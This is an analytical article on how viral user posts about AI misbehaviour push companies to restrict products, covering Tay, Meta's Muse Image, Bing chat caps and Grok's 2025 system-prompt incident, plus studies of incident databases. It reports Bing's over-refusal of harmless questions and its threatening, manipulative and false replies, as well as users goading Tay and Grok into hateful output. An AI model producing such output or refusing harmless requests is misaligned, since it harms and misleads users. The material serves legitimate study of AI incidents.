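# How viral user demonstrations lead companies to restrict AI products

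## What the cycle is and which cases count

Companies that release chatbots, image generators and driver-assistance systems (software that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road) cannot test everything the public will try. Users discover behavior the company did not test, and some of them post it. When a post spreads widely enough, the company may restrict what the product can do, sometimes within days. This pattern is at least ten years old and has recurred in very different products. How much good it does is debatable. A quick restriction may stop a harm, or it may only push the same misuse to another product. It may also divert safety staff from larger problems to whatever has recently embarrassed the company.

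A demonstration is a public post, video or screenshot in which a user shows an AI product being misused or behaving badly. The user's motive does not matter, so a prankster, a worried parent and a journalist can all produce one. A private bug report does not count because nobody else sees it. A reactive restriction is a limit that a company imposes on a product already in use, at least partly because of a demonstration. The demonstration need not be the only cause, since companies seldom act for a single reason. This definition excludes limits that a company sets before launch and limits that result from its own testing.

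In rough outline, the cycle begins when a user finds a behaviour in an AI product and posts it. Other people copy the trick, or report it to the company or the press, and the company restricts the product. Users then adapt by rewording their requests, moving elsewhere or giving up. In time, the company keeps, narrows or lifts the restriction. Real cases skip stages or combine two of them.

### Tay, March 2016

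Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot with its own Twitter account, went through most of these stages in a week. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched it on 23 March 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). They gave it the manner of a good-natured young American woman and meant it to be amusing.

Users soon discovered that Tay would try to answer questions on taboo topics, often with extremely offensive results. Neowin explained that it would also repeat a sentence on request, so anyone could make it publish a hateful tweet. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours of the launch, the account was parroting users and then producing racially and politically charged tweets of its own.

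Tay replied in public, so users who found the behaviour published it at the same time. People then shared the tweets widely and without context, which presumably made it hard for readers to tell a dictated sentence from one Tay had composed. On the Thursday, a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That may well be true, but it is also the explanation that suits Microsoft best, and a bot that repeats anything on command can go wrong without much coordination.

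By Friday 25 March Microsoft had confirmed that Tay was offline, and Peter Lee, its head of research, had published an apology. The company wrote that it would bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values". But on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test. Tay posted some tweets about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again. This case lacks the stage at which users adapt to new restrictions, because Microsoft took the bot offline instead of restricting it.

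### The means of restriction

Withdrawing the whole product is the bluntest response, and companies have several milder ones.

Some of these restrictions ration access. A usage cap limits how much one person can do. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft limited the number of messages in a conversation with its Bing chatbot. A paywall limits a function to paying subscribers. In January 2026, xAI put some of the image generation by its chatbot Grok behind one. A regional block turns a function off in particular countries.

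Other restrictions change what the product will produce. A developer can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot before the user's first message, without retraining the model. It can also add a separate filter that blocks some requests or outputs, using either a word list or a trained classifier (a model that sorts material into permitted and forbidden).

The remaining kinds of restriction change the product itself. In a feature removal, the company takes out one function and leaves the rest. In a rollback, it replaces the released version of a model or program with an earlier one. Carmakers can also tighten the conditions under which driver assistance works by sending a software update to cars they have already sold, as Tesla did in 2016.

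Most of these measures have ordinary uses unrelated to safety or publicity. A cap saves computing power, a paywall brings in money, and a rollback may fix a fault that no user posted about. So outsiders can infer very little about a company's reasons from the limit alone.

### When a demonstration counts as the cause

Calling a restriction reactive means claiming that if nobody had posted the demonstration, the company would not have imposed the restriction, or would have imposed it at a different time or in a different form. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, but three kinds of evidence bear on it.

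One kind of evidence is the company's own explanation. It is strongest when the company names the behaviour that users exposed, and weaker when the company speaks vaguely of feedback or improvements. Companies also have reasons to distort their explanations. They may overstate users' influence because listening to users sounds better than taking a lawyer's advice, or understate it because a scheduled improvement sounds better than a retreat.

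Timing is weaker evidence than it seems that a viral post caused a restriction. The restriction must come after the post has spread, and the sooner it comes, the more likely the connection seems. But companies change new products often, especially in the first weeks, so any change made then will fall close to some complaint.

Rival explanations therefore need checking. If the company announced the change before the post appeared, the post did not cause it. A lawsuit or a regulator's order is harder to assess, because the regulator may have learned of the problem from the same post. If so, the post is still a remote cause, but the order better explains the company's decision.

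Tay meets all the criteria. Microsoft linked both its apology and its conditions for bringing Tay back to what users had done with the bot. It withdrew Tay within two days of the launch, so the withdrawal was probably not planned in advance.

### A borderline case: Meta's Muse Image

Ten years later, Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, produced a case that is much harder to classify. On 7 July 2026 it launched an image generator, Muse Image, inside its assistant Meta AI. One function let a user tag any adult's public Instagram account and include that person's likeness in a new picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the people pictured were not notified, and account holders who objected had to opt out. Meta removed the function on the afternoon of 10 July, less than 77 hours after the launch. It announced the removal in a note at the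 top of its original launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), and conceded there that the function had "missed the mark".

The case looks straightforward if we accept Meta's explanation that it removed the function because of feedback. The timing also fits, and is better evidence here than usual. Shortly before the removal, Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was receiving a lot of feedback and was being thoughtful about the next steps. Meta is unlikely to have described the situation that way if it had already planned to drop the function.

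A rival explanation is that Meta was responding to pressure from the Indian government. Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature* relays a report in India's *Economic Times* that the government planned to examine whether the tool complied with its deepfake rules. India had made those rules much stricter in February, requiring anyone who generates illegal content to take it down within three hours of notification instead of 36. Meta has a large presence in India, so the prospect of an inquiry may have influenced its decision. But the report is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the Indian plan came before or after that decision. A plan to examine the tool is also not an order to remove it, and the obvious response to trouble in one country would have been to block the tool there. Nearly three weeks after the removal, the law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout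 shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) attributed it to widespread criticism from users and organisations. Lawyers writing for corporate clients would have had every reason to mention a regulator's intervention if they had known of one.

Publicity very probably caused the removal, but a demonstration may not have, because most of what spread was warning and advice. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes many posts that raised privacy concerns and told Instagram users how to opt out. According to Straight Arrow, one news account told its 3.3 million followers that Meta had enrolled them in "something gross". The Good Law Project, a British nonprofit, posted a video on how to switch the setting off, and SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, gave its members similar instructions. *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2026) describes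 the closest thing to a demonstration, a test by a reporter at the technology site CNET. In under a minute, the reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate, and the colleague did not know until somebody told her.

Putting someone's face on a pirate is hardly abuse, and it is close to what Meta built the function for. Microsoft never wanted racist tweets from Tay, and users had to push the bot to get them, whereas people objected to the intended use of Muse Image. Meta told Axios that the generator had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, but even perfect protections of that kind would have allowed the pirate picture. *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who said the setting should "absolutely be opt-in". The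 talent agency CAA wanted documented consent. *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, says that pictures already made from someone's photos would remain after that person opted out.

CMS reached much the same diagnosis. The technology was not particularly novel, and the trouble lay in notice, default settings and consent, along with the risk of impersonation. (The firm also writes of Meta using public posts to "train" the generator. What Meta announced was narrower: the photos served as a reference for a new picture.)

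Meta withdrew only the tagging of public accounts, although the Identity Theft Resource Center told listeners that Meta had pulled the Muse Image feature from Instagram entirely. Barmann (2026) noted in *Meta Disables Misguided AI Image-Grabbing Feature* that the generator itself apparently remained live, and it was still available in October, according to Pixsy's *Meta's Muse Image and your Instagram photos* (2026). Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow that users could still "remix" other people's posts unless those people opted out, and that Meta had not removed the pictures made during the three days. She is the main source for the claim about remixing, although Pixsy also still advises users to turn off reuse of their posts.

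On balance, Muse Image belongs among the cases, labelled as a feature removal that followed public complaint. It meets the strict definition of a reactive restriction only if a journalist's harmless test and many warnings count as demonstrations. The label matters for judging the remedy, because a company can try to block a trick that users have found, but if users object to a default, it has to change the default or remove the function.

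### The cases that drop out of sight

Both stories are easy to tell because they ended in a restriction, which creates a selection problem for anyone estimating how often demonstrations work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users post 100 demonstrations in a year and ten lead to restrictions. Observers remember all ten but only five of the 90 that companies ignored. The success rate among the remembered cases is then ten in 15, or two thirds, even though the true rate is one in ten.

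To work out what publicity contributes, one needs to know both the true rate and how often companies restrict behaviours that nobody has posted about. If they fix one in ten of those as well, the posts in this example did not change the number of fixes, though they may have changed which faults companies fixed first, and how fast.

Demonstrations that companies ignore are hard to count because following them up is tedious and often inconclusive. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* describes a case that would need this follow-up. A Reddit user had edited a selfie with Meta AI, and Instagram later showed him a slideshow of AI-generated pictures of himself in a maze of mirrors. He posted about it, and the press covered it. To classify the case, a researcher would have to find out what Meta then did with the feature. That could be hard because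 the feature was only a test, and companies often end tests without telling anyone.

Incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI failures and harms, help with part of this. The AI Incident Database lists Tay as Incident 6 and includes Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), among the reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, runs a monitor whose entry on Muse Image, *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), is dated 8 July, two days before Meta gave way, so the case was selected before its outcome was known. A researcher who took every entry from a given month and traced what each company did afterwards would therefore avoid the worst of the bias towards successful demonstrations. But these collections draw mostly on news coverage, so they would still miss posts that the press never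 noticed.

Quiet fixes are harder to document because they may leave no public trace. Even with a union, a talent agency and several news outlets watching, the company announced the Muse Image removal by editing an old blog post on a Friday afternoon. Barmann credits the journalist Dylan Byers with spotting the edit first. A company that changes a system prompt or tightens a filter doesn't have to publish even that much, and an outsider who later notices that a request no longer works usually can't tell when or why it stopped working.

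## How publicity turns a user's post into a company decision

Companies seldom disclose who persuaded them to change a product, so outsiders have to reconstruct how a user's post led to the decision. Once other users have reproduced the behaviour and reporters have covered it, regulators, advertisers, app stores, business partners or investors may start to ask questions. There is good evidence for the early steps and for some of the pressure from regulators, but outsiders mostly infer commercial pressure from what companies have to lose.

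### From the post to the press

Zoom users noticed that the service's virtual backgrounds tended to work worse for people with darker skin, and some tweeted about it. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), Zoom did not respond until one of the tweets went viral. It then invited that tweet's author to a call. He later posted that he had no reason to doubt the company was serious about fixing the problem, but the public never learned what Zoom had promised.

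Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon algorithms, which ranged from chatbots to programs that allocate welfare benefits. In 24 cases, the organisation had abandoned the algorithm in at least one of the places that used it. The researchers divide the campaigns into six phases. People discover that an algorithm exists or does harm, diagnose the problem by testing it or digging up records, and disseminate what they found. A dialogue with the owner follows, then a decision, and finally the "death" of the algorithm, when the people it harmed may seek redress. Campaigns often skip or repeat phases.

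Cases with many reactions and reposts were significantly more likely to get a timely response. Cases that the parties settled privately, as at Zoom, were significantly less likely to end in a fix or a withdrawal. Both findings suggest that publicity pushes companies to act, but the researchers chose cases partly because enough public documentation existed to reconstruct them, so they were mostly comparing campaigns that were already well known to differing degrees.

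One burst of attention may not be enough to make an organization back down. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, ran a wellness chatbot called Tessa. When an Instagram user posted about harmful advice she had received from it, the association's vice-president of communications accused her of lying. The accusation angered other users, and the vice-president deleted and retracted it. The association later abandoned Tessa. Johnson and colleagues found the same sequence of denial and retreat in many of their cases.

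Reporters also ask companies for comment, and their requests are harder to ignore than complaints from a crowd of strangers. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) describe a class of company reactions made in answer to private questions from journalists or regulators. Many of these answers blame somebody else. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said an outside firm had supplied the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. Alexandr Wang of Meta was also answering a reporter when he acknowledged the complaints about Muse Image. Press questions can evidently get a company to make a statement, but the statement commits it to very little.

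### Who can make a company act

Officials have more leverage. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting an algorithm that predicted the risk of child maltreatment. It decided to halt the pilot two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about such tools, according to Johnson and colleagues. Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department immediately after the story with questions about racial bias. The sequence from press coverage to political pressure to a decision is unusually well documented, although nobody can separate the story's effect from the senator's. The case is only a parallel to the cycle of viral posts, because a public agency owned the pilot and the story came from reporters.

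Regulators are also often involved in AI incidents more broadly. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) classified what followed 1,060 AI incidents. Government bodies took part in 220 of the 357 incidents that led to an investigation, and in 101 of the 114 that led to penalties such as fines or criminal charges.

Formal enforcement is slow, however. Johnson and colleagues found that when courts or agencies forced an organisation to give up an algorithm, the decision took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home-care benefits. Enforcement this slow cannot explain a restriction that comes within three days of a post, but the prospect of enforcement might, especially if a regulator has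 already called the company.

The evidence on commercial pressure is much weaker, partly because of how researchers collect it. Xiao and colleagues sorted the people and organisations involved into ten groups, including regulators, journalists, advocacy groups and the general public. Advertisers, app stores, business partners and investors have no group of their own. Even if a news article had mentioned an app store's threat to remove a product, the results would not clearly show it.

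*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) includes a label for restrictions on market access, which covers delistings, bans on buying from a supplier and voluntary halts to sales. The label shows that some responses to AI incidents are commercial. But a delisting is a sanction already carried out, and the more interesting question is how often the threat of one changes a company's decision.

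The same study notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $100 billion in market value at about the time that critics were questioning its readiness in AI. Google's chatbot Bard had just given a wrong answer in an advertisement. Investors evidently notice public mistakes, but this one appeared in Google's own advertisement, not a user's post, and the fall in share price doesn't show that investors wanted the product restricted. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure and financial projections lay behind some of the decisions they studied, but they present this as speculation because they worked from public documents.

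Advertisers do not want their brands to appear beside abusive output, so a company that depends on advertising has reason to act before any of them complains. This argument is plausible but hard to confirm or rule out, because a company that acted this early would leave no record of advertisers' influence.

### Repetition and shock: two theories

Two theories from the study of public policy may explain why some posts get a response and others do not. The first, from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim about a risk, which makes it easier to recall and so more believable, and more people then repeat it.

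Alarm spreads because people who know little about a matter treat other people's beliefs as evidence, and because people who have doubts may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that became notorious for buried chemical waste. In their example, A and B call it dangerous. C is unconvinced but agrees aloud, for fear of seeming stupid or callous. D then hears three people call it dangerous and no one disagree, so she becomes sincerely alarmed, though she would have felt safe if she had known what C really thought. As the alarm spreads, doubts become harder to find, which Kuran and Sunstein call an unavailability cascade.

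Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs." They do not regard such people as necessarily dishonest or harmful, since a campaign can draw attention to a real problem that everyone has been ignoring. The danger is that public attention may not match the size of the risk. In 1996, collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States, but the news media seldom covered them, while reports about waste dumps were widespread.

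The theory implies that a demonstration involving an AI product will get a response if it is vivid, easy to repeat and similar to an earlier scare, particularly if the audience has little information of its own. A problem's severity makes a response more likely only as far as people can see it. Under the theory, nearly identical demonstrations could also have very different results. If the first reports make a problem look minor, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish and the matter is dropped. This makes the theory hard to refute. Kuran and Sunstein concede that small accidents can decide the outcome and that it isn't always possible to identify them afterwards.

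Love Canal is an imperfect model for AI products because few residents could test the water, while anyone with a Twitter account could test Tay. When 100 users try a trick and it works for all of them, their results are real evidence that the behaviour exists, but 100 reposts of one screenshot are not. The copying stage of the cycle is therefore partly a crude form of replication. It does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the behaviour or how much harm it does, so a cascade can still mislead people about both.

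The other theory gives more importance to the event itself. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He treats such disasters as focusing events, which are sudden disasters that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. A disaster is at first only a potential focusing event, because only some disasters change the political agenda and fewer change policy.

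On this view, a demonstration would get a response when it is sudden and the harm is obvious to everyone at once. Harm that builds up slowly would get less attention, even if the total is larger. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people creates no single event to prompt public outrage.

Tay looks like a focusing event because it went wrong in public within hours, and Muse Image looks more like a cascade because of its many repeated warnings, although either theory could easily be applied to either case. Kuran and Sunstein themselves think a striking event usually sets off a cascade. The theories differ most clearly over a long series of minor posts, which could feed a cascade without ever amounting to a focusing event.

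Both theories were built to explain governments, but companies can move faster. A legislature needs hearings and votes, while a developer can edit a system prompt in an afternoon. We should therefore expect companies to respond to smaller shocks than governments do, and to reverse their decisions more easily.

### How often publicised incidents lead to restrictions

Xiao and colleagues provide the most useful counts. They took their 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC incident repository, using entries from before December 2024. After reading through the collection, they analysed 200 incidents in depth and listed ten kinds of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's language model, to apply the list to the full set. For each incident, the model extracted who had done what from the summary and linked news articles, then labelled which kinds of response were present. The table shows six of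 the ten, and an incident can appear in several rows.

| Response | Incidents | Share of all incidents | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | 85% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | 80% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% | 90% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | 80% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | 85% |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | 85% |

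None of these rows exactly matches a reactive restriction. A new filter would presumably count as a design change, and Meta's removal of account tagging as the end of a feature. When the video company Synthesia limited content creation to verified business customers, Xiao and colleagues counted that as a policy change, a category that is not in the table.

The published totals suggest that roughly 20% to 26% of incidents led to some change in the product, if the coding is right. Removals, design changes and discontinuations add up to 280, so at most 26% of incidents had any of them. For the lower bound, Xiao and colleagues report that 28% of incidents had at least one of these three responses or a change in law or policy, and subtracting all 79 changes in law or policy leaves about 20%.

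Even that range is too high for reactive restrictions, because it includes recalls that followed pressure from regulators and repairs that restrict nothing. LinkedIn, for example, reduced an algorithm's gender bias by giving it a more diverse set of names. Most incidents in the repository led to no recorded change in the product, and companies were far more likely to issue a statement than to change anything.

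The coding is good enough for that broad conclusion but less reliable for the rare responses. Three researchers checked the model against their own judgment on 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response. It identified the response correctly 87% of the time and who was responsible for it 79% of the time. An accuracy of 85% in one category means three mistakes in 20 incidents, and the paper does not break these down into false alarms and misses. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 1,000 incidents in which nobody discontinued anything, about 20 of the 47 discontinuations it counted would be false, but if it mostly missed real ones, 47 is too low.

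Like other incident databases, the repository relies on news reports, so it overrepresents prominent cases. If prominence makes a company more likely to respond, this probably inflates the response rate. The repository also misses quiet fixes, which lowers the rate. The selection problem remains too, because the repository has no unpublicised cases for comparison.

The row for public outcry comes closest to measuring a crowd's effect. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, dropped its "hot" filter after users and critics objected that it reinforced racist standards of beauty. But at least about 200 incidents led to a product change and only 95 involved outcry, so more than 100 changes must have happened without any outcry that the model detected, and public anger is evidently not necessary. Xiao and colleagues told the model to count only explicit reports of public reaction, so an incident could receive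 heavy press coverage and still not qualify. They do not report how many of the 95 incidents with outcry led to a change, which would be the most useful number here.

Popchanovska and colleagues worked with more material, but their units were news articles, which are less suitable. They combined three incident databases into a set of 9,705 articles and used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the actions that people took in response. About 6,900 articles mentioned at least one action. The researchers then tried to fit these actions into an existing list of 23 ways to reduce AI risk, which other researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks. No entry on the list properly covered a company switching something off.

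The revised list adds "system and feature restrictions", meaning technical or product-level actions that limit, disable or remove an AI system's capabilities. A separate new entry covers limits on who may use a system or where. The original list may have lacked system and feature restrictions because frameworks written in advance tend to describe precautions such as testing and monitoring, while a company in trouble often turns a system or feature off.

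The study does not show how common restrictions are. The model assigned 23,994 labels, and 9,629 of them, or 40%, went to nine new entries in the list. But those entries also cover lawsuits, fines, compensation, investigations, staff training and outright denials, so the total is not a count of restrictions. The reported "67%" expansion is the ratio of labels in new entries to labels in old ones, while the list itself grew by 39%, from 23 entries to 32. Counting articles also gives extra weight to the incidents the press covered most, and the same incident can appear in more than one database, as Tay does.

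The checking was also less formal. The researchers reviewed 300 classified texts and revised their prompts until they were satisfied with the results, but they give no accuracy rate. They report that different prompts changed each category's share of the labels by only 1% to 3%, which shows that the model was consistent but doesn't establish that its labels were correct.

The two studies also differ on what Air Canada did after its chatbot misinformed a customer. Xiao and colleagues say the airline promised to update the chatbot, while Popchanovska and colleagues say it suspended the chatbot entirely. The airline may have done both at different times.

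### Publicity or severity

Richards and colleagues seem at first to offer the most direct evidence that publicity drives action. They examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors tag reports that contain a response. Only 48 had such a tag. The three with the most tags were all public controversies: fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, the invented authors at *Sports Illustrated*, and the inaccurate historical pictures from Google's chatbot Gemini.

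But only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses were official statements from the companies responsible, which is what the editors intended the tag to record. Many of the others recorded what parents, victims, legislators and other outsiders did. Incidents that caused a controversy therefore had the most "responses" largely because the tags covered the controversy itself. The number of reports on an incident can't serve as a measure of publicity either. One prolific contributor told the researchers that he or she stopped adding articles on an incident when they held nothing new, or when time ran out.

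Severe harm alone does not guarantee a response, at least from public bodies. Richards and colleagues found only one response among the incidents in which government use of AI harmed the public, even though these included wrongful arrests. In Chicago, a man spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge that relied on an AI system for locating gunfire, before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

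Richards and colleagues also suggest, on what they call tentative evidence, that who is harmed affects how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay offended users, but opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. If that pattern holds more widely, companies may be responding to the injured party's ability to make trouble for them, rather than to publicity or the severity of the harm. Publicity would then matter most to individual users, who have few other ways to make trouble.

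None of the four studies of AI incidents measures severity and publicity separately and compares their effects. This gap is important because reporters tend to cover serious harm, so companies would respond more often to publicised incidents even if they cared only about severity. A proper test would compare incidents of similar severity that received different amounts of attention, including some that were never known outside the company. Companies hold the records needed for this. Comparing public incidents with the risks that companies disclose would be only a partial test.

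Based on the data so far, publicity probably makes a company respond sooner, usually with a statement. It remains unproven that companies act on publicity rather than severity, and the low rate of product changes is evidence against any simple version of that claim. If attention were enough to trigger a restriction, far more than a quarter of these incidents would have ended in one.

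## Restrictions on chatbots

A chatbot's model writes each reply by continuing a text that contains the system prompt and the conversation so far. A company can therefore change the replies by shortening conversations, editing the prompt or returning to an earlier version of the model. Companies have taken each of these steps after users published replies that embarrassed them. Microsoft shortened conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023. In 2025 xAI edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok, and OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT.

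### Conversation caps: Bing, February 2023

Microsoft opened the Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in February 2023 and at first let them talk to it for as long as they liked. It ran on a version of OpenAI's language model customised for search. Users soon posted conversations in which its replies turned despondent, manipulative or threatening. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* mentions that the chatbot threatened its supposed enemies with harm and lawsuits.

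Reporters got similar results. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a reporter at The Verge asked the chatbot for gossip about Microsoft. It replied, presumably falsely, that it had controlled its developers' webcams. When a reporter at The New York Times asked about its inner desires, it declared its love for him and said that he and his wife did not love each other. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) relays a conversation with The Washington Post in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when the user turned out to be a journalist.

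On 15 February, after a week of testing, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, which traces the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions and gives two likely reasons. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to reflect the tone of the person talking to it. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

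Both reasons make sense given how the model works, because its own replies become part of the text that it continues. If a user asks something hostile at the tenth turn and gets a slightly hostile answer, the model's next reply continues a text in which both sides are hostile, so another hostile reply fits better than a polite one. After 20 turns like this, the quarrel may be much longer than the system prompt, which contains the instruction to be polite. Bing also inserted search results into the text. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model sometimes failed to distinguish those results from its own answers and the user's questions.

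On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Microsoft cleared the context (the accumulated text of the conversation), so the model started again from its standing instructions. A strange first reply could therefore affect at most the next four.

The daily limit did not help with any of this, since 50 turns is ten full sessions and each one started clean. Microsoft did not explain what it was for. (Tom's Hardware took it to mean 50 sessions a day, which would have allowed five times as many turns.)

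A Microsoft spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The remaining 10% or so would all have exceeded the five-turn cap, even if Microsoft was counting the chatbot's replies as messages. Microsoft also said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but that figure understates the cap's effect, because a conversation of 50 messages is at least five times as long as the cap allowed. The cap was much stricter than Microsoft's diagnosis required. Microsoft had found trouble at 15 questions but stopped users at five, perhaps because it doubted that 15 was a sharp boundary.

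A cap on conversation length cannot fix problems that appear in the first few replies. Users had also caught the chatbot getting the current year and financial calculations wrong, which it could do in its first answer. The model also still mirrored users' tone, though this had less time to develop. Microsoft seems to have recognised the cap's limits, because it also made the chatbot end the conversation when a user asked anything "personal". Tom's Hardware found that the chatbot treated "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?" as personal. This was over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

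Microsoft said only that the cap was based on feedback. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* attributes it to the many bad examples people had shared. The best evidence for that view is how quickly Microsoft's plans changed. On the Wednesday it was considering a tool that would let users refresh the context themselves, and by the Friday it had imposed a mandatory cap. Its data on long conversations can hardly have changed much in two days, while the press coverage was still growing.

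Microsoft first loosened the limits the following Tuesday, to six turns per session and 60 per day. By 24 February the daily limit was 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who announced the increase, also described two technical changes. One was a tagging system, which gHacks says helped the model track who had said what. The other was a revised system prompt that relaxed some constraints, and Parakhin called it a prerequisite for longer conversations.

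Microsoft raised the limits further over the next few months. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* records a rise from ten turns per session and 120 per day to 15 and 150. Microsoft then tested limits of 20 and 200 over a weekend "to see how things go", and on 1 June it announced limits of 30 and 300, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported. The new session limit allowed conversations twice as long as the ones Microsoft had blamed in February.

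The cap therefore seems to have served as a stopgap while engineers worked on the confusion itself. It is hard to judge how well they succeeded because nobody has published how often conversations went wrong at each limit. Any improvement may have come mostly from the tags or from the new prompt, and some users may also have lost interest in provoking the chatbot.

### System prompt edits: Grok, July 2025

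Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users tag it on Musk's social network X, so its bad replies are published immediately. On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated.

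By Tuesday 8 July Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. In one widely viewed thread, it linked a stranger's X account to a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and made an antisemitic remark about the surname on the account. NPR found what appeared to be the video in the screenshot on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the floods. When users asked Grok to explain the remark, it replied with a series of stereotypes about Jews. The founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, drew attention to the posts. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

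xAI used several restrictions within a day. It deleted posts, and at about 3:13 pm Pacific time it disabled Grok's replies on X. It also removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. In a statement that evening, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes, the company wrote that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This presumably meant a filter.

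In a longer statement a few days later, xAI (2025) said that it had disabled the replies because of "increased abusive usage" and that feedback from X users had significantly helped it monitor Grok. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reports that the deletions came after users complained.

A few words in a system prompt can have such large effects partly because the prompt is present in every conversation, so an edit reaches all users at once. Models also don't follow instructions the way ordinary programs execute commands. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. "Politically incorrect" has no fixed meaning for a model. In the text that models learn from, the phrase can introduce a mild joke about office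 etiquette or outright hate speech, and a developer cannot be sure in advance which the model will imitate.

Instructions also interact with each other and with the post the chatbot is answering. In its longer statement, xAI blamed an update at about 11 pm on Monday 7 July, in which old code added outdated instructions to the prompt. To find out which ones mattered, the company ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour persists, and identified three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its answer, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the answer engaging.

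Only one of these lines mentions politics. The instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when Grok replies to a cat picture, but following it in reply to a neo-Nazi's post means writing like a neo-Nazi. xAI found that the lines had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. A reviewer who read each line separately might well have approved all three. Bing's model had also mirrored its users, but Microsoft never wanted it to, whereas Grok was instructed to do so.

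Musk gave a shorter explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Like Microsoft's remarks about a coordinated effort to abuse Tay, this puts much of the blame on users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

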